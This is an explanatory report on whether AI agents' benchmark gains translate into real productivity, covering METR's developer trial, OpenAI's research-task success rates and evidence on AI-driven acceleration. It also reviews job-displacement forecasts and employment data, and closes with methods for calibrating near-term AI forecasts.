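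## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

In 2025, while agents' scores on coding tests were rising fast, METR ran a trial to measure how much AI helped programmers with work they would have done anyway. The trial did not show the rapid gains that appear in METR's own time-horizon chart.

### A trial with experienced developers

METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. Each developer listed real tasks on their project, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly split the tasks into two groups. Developers could use any AI tools they liked for one group and none for the other. Because the split was random, any large difference in time between the groups probably came from AI rather than from differences in the tasks or developers. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with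 a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI. They had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and after finishing the work they still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's researchers, told IBM that METR did not yet have a good explanation for the gap between how fast developers felt they worked and their measured speed. Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 developers, suggested that people treat the model as a button that might solve the whole problem at once, and keep pressing it because that is more fun than the alternative.

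Models from the same period could do impressive things on tests. Joel Becker of METR told the 2025 AI Engineer conference that AI sometimes succeeded at machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench that were beyond his own abilities. But METR times people who are new to each test task, whereas the developers in the trial knew their projects very well and had less to gain from help. Real projects also have stricter standards than tests. METR found in a March 2026 note that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the projects they were written for.

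The trial covered 16 people using early-2025 tools on familiar code, so it is weak evidence about beginners or later models. METR's follow-up study found a speedup with newer models, but the method no longer worked well because some developers declined to take part and others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

Suppose AI would halve the time for three of a developer's ten one-hour jobs and make no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps those three out of the study, the trial will find no effect, although AI would save 15% of the developer's time across all ten. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once. Three one-hour jobs done side by side take one hour in total, but timing each job separately doesn't capture that saving. The follow-up's speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times is therefore probably too low, and no one knows by how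 much.

### Felt speed and counts of code

Without a reliable trial, people inside AI companies have mostly relied on staff surveys and on how much code staff produce. The 2025 trial is a reason to distrust the surveys, a point METR (2026) made in May when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of the staff survey Anthropic had cited, and noted its own difficulty in getting calibrated answers to similar questions.

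Reported gains have since become much larger. In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the company faster by the same amount.

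Counts of code are objective but hard to interpret. In July, METR (2026) described two possible explanations for an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, but extra code is not worth much, so researchers spend the time they save on other work, such as deciding what to try. Or AI may have sped up coding much less, but extra code is very valuable, so researchers write much more of it.

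### How often agents finish the work researchers give them

OpenAI has published a more direct measure, the share of real research tasks that its agents complete without help. An AI classifier judges each session and estimates how long the task would take a person. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

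The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others reported by TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and by iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories overlap.

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
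| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing demanding software, which is close to what coding tests measure, and best at monitoring and explaining. Monitoring jobs may be easier, but ranking these kinds of work by AI's test scores would probably have given a different order.

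OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The figures overstate the agents' progress if researchers learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, but understate it if researchers came to trust agents with harder jobs. OpenAI had reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, which suggests they were trusting agents with harder jobs. Comparing tasks of similar length only partly corrects for changes in what researchers delegate.

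In one poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The researchers also complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that someone has to check closely.

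### Naam's comparison with the charts

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which also reproduced Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, he estimated that agents could succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which had published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

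Naam compared these figures with the 80% time horizons that the companies' models should have according to tests. METR had not measured those horizons, so Naam inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Among models that METR has measured, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The test-based estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and roughly six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer than the real tasks at those companies.

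Part of this gap comes from measuring task times in two different ways. Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR uses to time tasks. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume such an expert, correcting for the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Ten is the top of the range, though, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

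The test side of the comparison is also an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was three to four hours, for Anthropic's Mythos preview. That is 11 to 15 times as long as the OpenAI figure, even though OpenAI's agents in October were newer.

Real requests can also be vague or impossible, and tools can break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for this, and found that the uncertainty did not change the overall conclusions much. Such problems matter far more at an 80% success rate than at 50%. If one request in ten can't be fulfilled as written, even a perfect agent succeeds only 90% of the time, which leaves little room for its own mistakes before it drops below 80%. Researchers can also step in during real work. If someone corrects the agent after five minutes, the session does not count as an unaided success, although the agent might have recovered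 without help, as agents in METR's tests can.

The gap is smaller after accounting for these objections, but it remains. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than forecast in the charts. The table shows a rough check, made by fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published success rates for the two length bands, with each band placed at its middle (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

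| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks measured. Rounding in one of the March percentages alone could put that doubling time anywhere from 11 months to about four years. The 50% row is much less sensitive. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, these test gains would imply that task lengths double about every 3.7 months.

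Agents improved on real tasks almost as fast as you would expect from tests by the 50% measure, but far more slowly by the 80% measure, as Naam found. The results differ because agents got much better at long tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones. Progress on the 50% measure helps a researcher who can check the results and discard the failures, but anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs progress on the 80% measure.

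Naam points out that exponential growth would soon make up for even a large gap if the gap stayed constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 20 months at four months each. A forecaster who used time horizons as a direct guide to real work would then make predictions that were less than two years too early. The error would be larger if the 80% figure kept growing as slowly as it did this year.

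### Whether AI is speeding up AI companies

An AI company's main product is better models, so test scores can also measure the results of its own real work. If agents help its researchers, its models should improve faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to find out whether Anthropic's models have.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on this assessment, which in November prompted the AI Futures Project to move its dates earlier. They examined training data, computing use and test scores, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Scores on their main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic seems to have made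 as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

The estimate depends on newer models that Anthropic had not released. Its earlier figure, in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and the newer models account for the difference. Three of them finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz argued on thezvi that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The internal models made that reading much harder to defend.

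METR had stronger evidence that the acceleration was real than that AI caused most of it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but said other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR's researchers that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, and seldom by doing projects entirely on its own.

The report says METR may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, because Anthropic improved for other reasons, or because its growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says METR may instead have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. The last possibility is the reverse of Naam's complaint.

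Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than extending a lead. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of it came from AI. If they are right, a forecaster who multiplied future progress by 1.9 and credited AI with most of the increase would be mistaking some of the effect of ordinary investment for the start of a feedback loop.

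Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic cut material from the published report. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and readers have to trust the majority's judgement.

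By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

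OpenAI falls between Anthropic and Google, and looks closer to Google. Its rate of 16.4 points a year is about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has estimated for the leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so comparing them is a poor way to measure acceleration.

AI may have contributed to Google's progress even though the pace stayed steady, because the pace might otherwise have slowed. METR had expected not to see a large acceleration at Anthropic, since improvements tend to get harder to find and progress depends on growth in computing power. But all three companies have had agents that write a great deal of code, and only Anthropic shows a clear change in the speed of progress. That is a good reason not to apply its figure of 1.9 to the whole industry.

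### Freelance projects

Nearly all of this evidence concerns software work and AI research by people who know the tools unusually well. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, data analysis and video animation. Half of the projects had taken more than about 11 hours.

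An agent receives the client's brief and the accompanying files and has to produce the finished work. Human reviewers then judge whether it is at least as good as the professional's. Human review avoids a weakness of METR's time-horizon tasks, which are limited to work that a program can score. Under this standard, an agent gets no credit for completing most of a project.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Leading models were already solving about three quarters of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, so coding scores were a poor guide to freelance work in general. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores on the index of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

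With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about six points either way, far less than the rise over the year. The gap between Fable and the other two models is also too wide to be luck. A forecaster would have struggled to predict either number from the first result. The best score doubled about every three months on average, but that pace can't continue, because the score would pass 100% in early 2027.

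Without help, agents now complete about two in five projects of a kind that often takes a professional a day or more. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can only do real work that takes a few minutes. It fits better with OpenAI's figures, in which agents often succeed at long tasks but are not reliable even at short ones. A client who sent every project to the best agent would still get substandard work almost six times in ten, and would have to be able to recognise it.

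The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do. Its projects start from a finished brief, so agents don't have to win clients, find out what they want, or adapt when they change their minds.

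## Have forecasts of job replacement come true?

Agents' gains on the Remote Labor Index reduce freelancers' work only if clients stop paying people to do it. People forecast this kind of replacement long before today's agents existed. Several of their forecasts were specific enough about a profession, a number or a date to compare with what happened.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026), and ten years have now passed.

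The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that the other researchers on stage did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from the advice that came with it, which depended on how many radiologists hospitals would need and was wrong. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% after 2016, from about 260 to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the country's supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. One hospital is weak evidence about a whole profession, but radiologists' average pay of $571,000 in 2025 does not suggest that there are too many of them.

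Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists is hard to score. In May 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He still thought he was right about the direction and wrong only about the timing.

In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published a trial in The Lancet that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. This is strong evidence that AI can take over much of one task and improve the result. But the trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it didn't test Hinton's prediction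 that AI alone would do better than radiologists.

### From doing a task to removing a job

Even when a machine can do a task, employers might never use it, because they also need to trust it, pay for it and fit it into their work. If they do use it, the job changes, and the worker spends the saved time on something else. A radiologist who reads fewer scans can perform more procedures or advise more doctors. The job disappears only if the employer decides that the remaining work isn't worth a salary.

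Whether automation reduces the number of people employers need depends on demand. Bessen argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) that employment in industries such as textiles and steel grew for decades while machines took over more of the work, because lower prices brought in so many customers. Employment fell only after people had most of the cloth and steel they wanted.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the labour that a service needs, so that each sale needs only 1 − s as much labour as before. If the price falls in the same proportion, sales rise to (1 − s)^(−ε) times their old level, where ε is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly customers respond to price. Multiplying sales by the labour needed for each gives:

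Employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

The table shows how many people an industry that once employed 100 would need.

| Share of the work AI takes over | Weak response (ε = 0.5) | Proportional response (ε = 1) | Strong response (ε = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| One third | 82 | 100 | 122 |
| 80% | 45 | 100 | 224 |

The calculation assumes that AI costs almost nothing and that customers get all the savings. It also fails if AI does all the work, because new customers then create no jobs. According to the Acton Institute, Bessen considers the difference between partial and complete automation crucial and found that most automation is partial.

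### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. News reports often repeated the figure as a forecast of lost jobs, but Frey and Osborne had estimated only how many people worked in jobs that could technically be automated.

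Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to help them label 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on whether computer-controlled equipment could do all their tasks. They then trained a statistical program on those labels, using nine scores from a government database for traits such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. The program gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70%. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many of these workers' jobs employers would automate.

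Later researchers looked at what individual workers do. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. They estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. The estimate is much lower because people with the same job title do different things, and many workers in "high-risk" occupations spend part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. In a second OECD paper, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) put 14% of jobs at high risk and expected another 32% to change substantially.

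These are all estimates of what is technically possible, so employment figures can't prove them right or wrong. If the 47% had been a forecast of mass unemployment by now, it would have been badly wrong, since the American unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has also held up poorly. They rated software developers and graphic designers as fairly safe because the work takes originality. Goldman Sachs economists now see AI reducing employment in graphic design, marketing, customer service and some technology jobs, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

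### How often automation removes a whole occupation

According to Time, Bessen also found that only one of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. That is a base rate of about 0.4% over 60 years.

The rate depends on what counts as automation. Fox News, which puts the total at 270, reports that another 32 occupations disappeared because demand for them fell and five because their technology became obsolete. Quartz's examples are boardinghouse keepers for lost demand and telegraph operators for obsolescence. New technology ended the telegraph operators' job, although no machine took over their tasks. Counting the five obsolete occupations as automated raises the rate to 2%, and counting every occupation that disappeared raises it to 14%.

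Even elevator operators lasted a long time. Inventors had an automatic elevator by 1900, but the public took about five decades to become comfortable riding in one.

The base rate is a reason to doubt claims that AI will eliminate a particular occupation within a few years. It is much less useful for judging claims that an occupation will shrink, because one that loses nine in ten of its workers still counts as surviving. It also comes from a period when machines could do little office work, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of language models.

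### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. These were two thirds of the company's customer-service chats and, by its estimate, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people for customer service again. He said that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person.

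Klarna's original claim was about how much work the assistant did. It can be true even if the company later needed more people for the difficult third of the chats, though many commentators took this as proof that AI had failed to replace the workers. The claim was still weak evidence of replacement because it counted conversations. A question about a payment date counted the same as a disputed charge, and the assistant probably got more of the easy conversations.

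Klarna shrank from about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly by not replacing people who left. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, partly credited AI. Counts of layoffs can miss reductions made this way.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of a wider effect also comes from hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of the extent to which language models could do their tasks.

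Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

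Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. Employers hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs, but young workers in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than others. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and they were steepest in the states that use Claude most. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use Claude mainly as a helper. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, whereas higher interest rates, for example, would be unlikely to produce it.

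Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Three of their own checks explain why:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. Adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 percentage points. Graduates may have been in trouble for other reasons, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. It is also possible that AI is best at what people learn from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.
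- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. They gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so more than two fifths of the fall only reversed the boom.
- A large Census Bureau survey shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree mostly on education, health and public administration.

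The 19% is therefore better evidence about young people in white-collar industries than about young workers in general.

### Studies that find little effect

Several studies using other data find no clear effect. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, worried this year that new graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with data for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change these results.

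These results are compatible with the payroll data. Young people who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may take one elsewhere, which could leave them worse off but not unemployed. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%.

Canadian data are a stronger challenge to the idea that AI is behind the fall in youth hiring. Statistics Canada compared hiring in the six months before ChatGPT with hiring in the six months before August 2026. Among people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs most open to replacement, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs most open to replacement.

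European findings on young workers conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes an ifo Institute index for Germany, which shows that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell by 14% from late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Eurofound, a European Union agency, found that across the EU, hiring had slowed at a similar rate for younger and older workers in the occupations that use AI most. However, Eurofound's young workers were mostly aged 15 to 29, a range wide enough to hide a fall among the youngest. It also grouped occupations by how much they actually use AI, while ifo grouped them by how much they could use it.

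A study of 25,000 workers in Denmark found no measurable change in pay or hours, although 64% of them used AI, according to IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究*, a Chinese report on similar research from Australia's central bank. AI saved the workers only 2.8% of their working time, so many job losses would be surprising.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to cut jobs at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three. A newer survey, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, also found no widespread displacement, but it found a larger risk for early-career and low-skilled workers.

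Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports the main figures from an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers. In the past year 11% of firms that use AI reduced their workforce, about the same as the 12% of firms that don't. Of the AI users that cut staff, 9% said AI had played a large part, which comes to about 1% of all firms that use it. However, growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, which would hide any jobs it removed when users are compared with non-users.

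### How many businesses use AI

AI can't replace many workers at businesses that don't use it. Lichtenberg reports Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. The share using it is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Overall use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago.

The Census Bureau widened its question about AI use in November 2025 to cover "any business function", so part of the jump between the older and newer figures comes from the wording. Reported use also depends on whom a survey asks. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms use AI, but that their executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. Neither figure shows whether AI has taken over an employee's work.

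### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its earlier growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers. They list AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

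The 1.5 million missing jobs are the gap between actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, and the roughly 33.4 million it would have reached if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. If annual growth after 2019 would have been about 0.7 percentage points lower anyway, for reasons unrelated to AI such as an ageing workforce, no jobs would be missing.

The timing also makes it less likely that AI was the sole cause. White-collar employment began falling in spring 2023, when agents such as AutoGPT were still getting stuck in loops. Employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, rather than because of what it could already do. Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues found that the job market for occupations exposed to AI was already weak in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

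In June, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. Even if AI had removed that many every month since ChatGPT's release, the total would be about 530,000, roughly a third of the missing jobs.

### What employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, around 0.1% of American jobs. This count is too low in that it leaves out hiring freezes and posts that companies leave empty, which is where the payroll data show AI's effect.

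The count may also be too high, because companies choose which reason to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's abilities did not fall and recover over those months, so the swings must come from the companies and how they explain their cuts. Some blame AI because they are cutting staff to pay for it. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger of the firm said in April that the money for those jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work.

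In a poll of 1,250 employed Americans, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% said they had landed a job that AI created, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Because the poll covered only people with jobs, it missed anyone who had lost one and not found another.

Employment in American call centres is 39% below its trend, according to Goldman Sachs. This is consistent with the replacement that Krithivasan of Tata Consultancy Services predicted in 2024. Some of the shortfall may instead be work that moved abroad, since employment in Philippine call centres was still growing in 2025.

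### Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and that unemployment might rise to between 10% and 20%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the payroll study, mentions the jobs prediction. The five years end in May 2030, but the forecast can't be scored without a resolution criterion, because Amodei said only that AI "could" eliminate the jobs.

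Young workers in the two most exposed groups of occupations are a reasonable stand-in for entry-level office staff. The plainest reading of "eliminate half" is that the number of them employed falls by half. That number fell by about 3% a year between November 2022 and June 2026, and would now have to fall by about 14% a year to reach half its 2022 level by May 2030. A more generous reading measures how far the number has fallen short of what it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. This shortfall grew by 4 percentage points in 11 months, to 19%. At that rate it would be about 36% by May 2030, so it would have to grow almost twice as fast to reach 50%.

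On current trends, the forecast fails on both readings, though it is not wildly wrong on the second. It could still come true if hiring falls faster as agents improve. Anthropic itself has cut the share of junior people among its new technical staff from 27% to 9% since early 2025, although it warns that it is an unusual company.

A fall in entry-level jobs would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The evidence for Amodei's forecast would be stronger if firms that automate with AI kept increasing their output while hiring fewer beginners, and if beginners' jobs stayed scarce after overall hiring recovered. It would be weaker if young people's job prospects improved along with everyone else's, or if hiring fell just as much in jobs that AI can't do, as it has in Canada. An unemployment rate still near 4% in 2030 would count against Amodei's warning about unemployment. It would not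 refute his warning about entry-level office jobs, since people can lose those jobs and find other work.

A recession would complicate all of these tests. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one worker in 11, and its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank has since described the expected wave of layoffs as delayed, and it expects employers to go on hiring and firing little for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, today's low layoffs are weak evidence against Amodei's forecast. But companies also stop hiring beginners in ordinary recessions, so if a recession came before 2030, researchers would have to work out how many of the lost jobs would have come back without AI.

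## How can near-term forecasts be better calibrated?

Many missed forecasts about agents came without a probability, and many others followed a trend that was already out of date. A forecaster looking one to three years ahead can guard against both faults by taking six steps in order:

1. Write a resolution criterion that also covers what happens if the test changes.
2. Choose a trend and a reference class before settling on an answer.
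3. Decide how much weight each deserves.
4. State a full distribution of outcomes instead of a single number.
5. Fix dates for checking the forecast, and write down what would change it.
6. Score the outcome, and use the errors to correct the next forecast.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure on forecasts about agents, and the evidence supports some steps better than others.

### Wording the question

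A resolution criterion should name the quantity, the body that will report it, the date, and conditions such as how many attempts an agent gets. It should also give the current value, checked on the day the question is asked, since an outdated baseline accounted for about 40% of the AI Digest survey's error on revenue in 2025. A precise criterion may not make anyone better at predicting, but without one the answers can be impossible to interpret.

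This happened to the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched events. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the institute had mixed up three questions:

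- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The survey asked the third question, but the report's main text treated the answers as if it had asked the first, and a footnote described the second. For example, someone might think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expect the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. Their answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The best answer to the third depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's similar example, it is about 35% of the panel if the score uses the squared gap between the forecast and the actual share, as this survey's did, and about 20% if it uses the unsquared gap.

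Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, and the question was three and a half pages long. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted answering the wrong question.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the design, arguing that a direct question could not be scored because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. It also said that the problem, which affected one question of 18, had no large effect on its findings. But a forecaster who answers "50%" may be unsure about AI, or may expect the panel to answer at random. It is better, as titotal recommends, to ask people directly what they expect and then add a question that can be scored.

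The choice of scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argued that this would pull people towards expecting fast progress. As an example of how much presentation can matter, it cites a survey on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples such as being struck by lightning.

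### Weighing a base rate against a trend

The most relevant reference class often contains too few cases to trust, so a forecaster can pull its base rate towards that of a broader class:

Adjusted rate = (hits + m × broad rate) / (cases + m)

Here m is the number of cases at which the narrow class gets half the weight. The choice of m is a matter of judgement, and 10 is a reasonable start. About 48% of the State of AI Report's one-year predictions came true, including six of the seven about tests but only one of the five that mention agents. With m at 10, the estimated rate for tests falls from 86% to 63%, and the rate for agents rises from 20% to 39%.

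If the trend also gives a probability, the forecaster can take a weighted average:

Forecast = w × trend's probability + (1 − w) × base rate

The weight w should depend on how directly the trend measures the outcome being forecast. Suppose the trend in a test's scores gives an 85% chance that agents will pass some threshold within a year. For a claim about that same test, a weight of 0.7 and the adjusted base rate of 63% give a forecast of 78%. For a claim that companies will adopt agents, the test is only indirect evidence, so a weight of 0.2 and the adjusted base rate of 47% for adoption claims give 55%.

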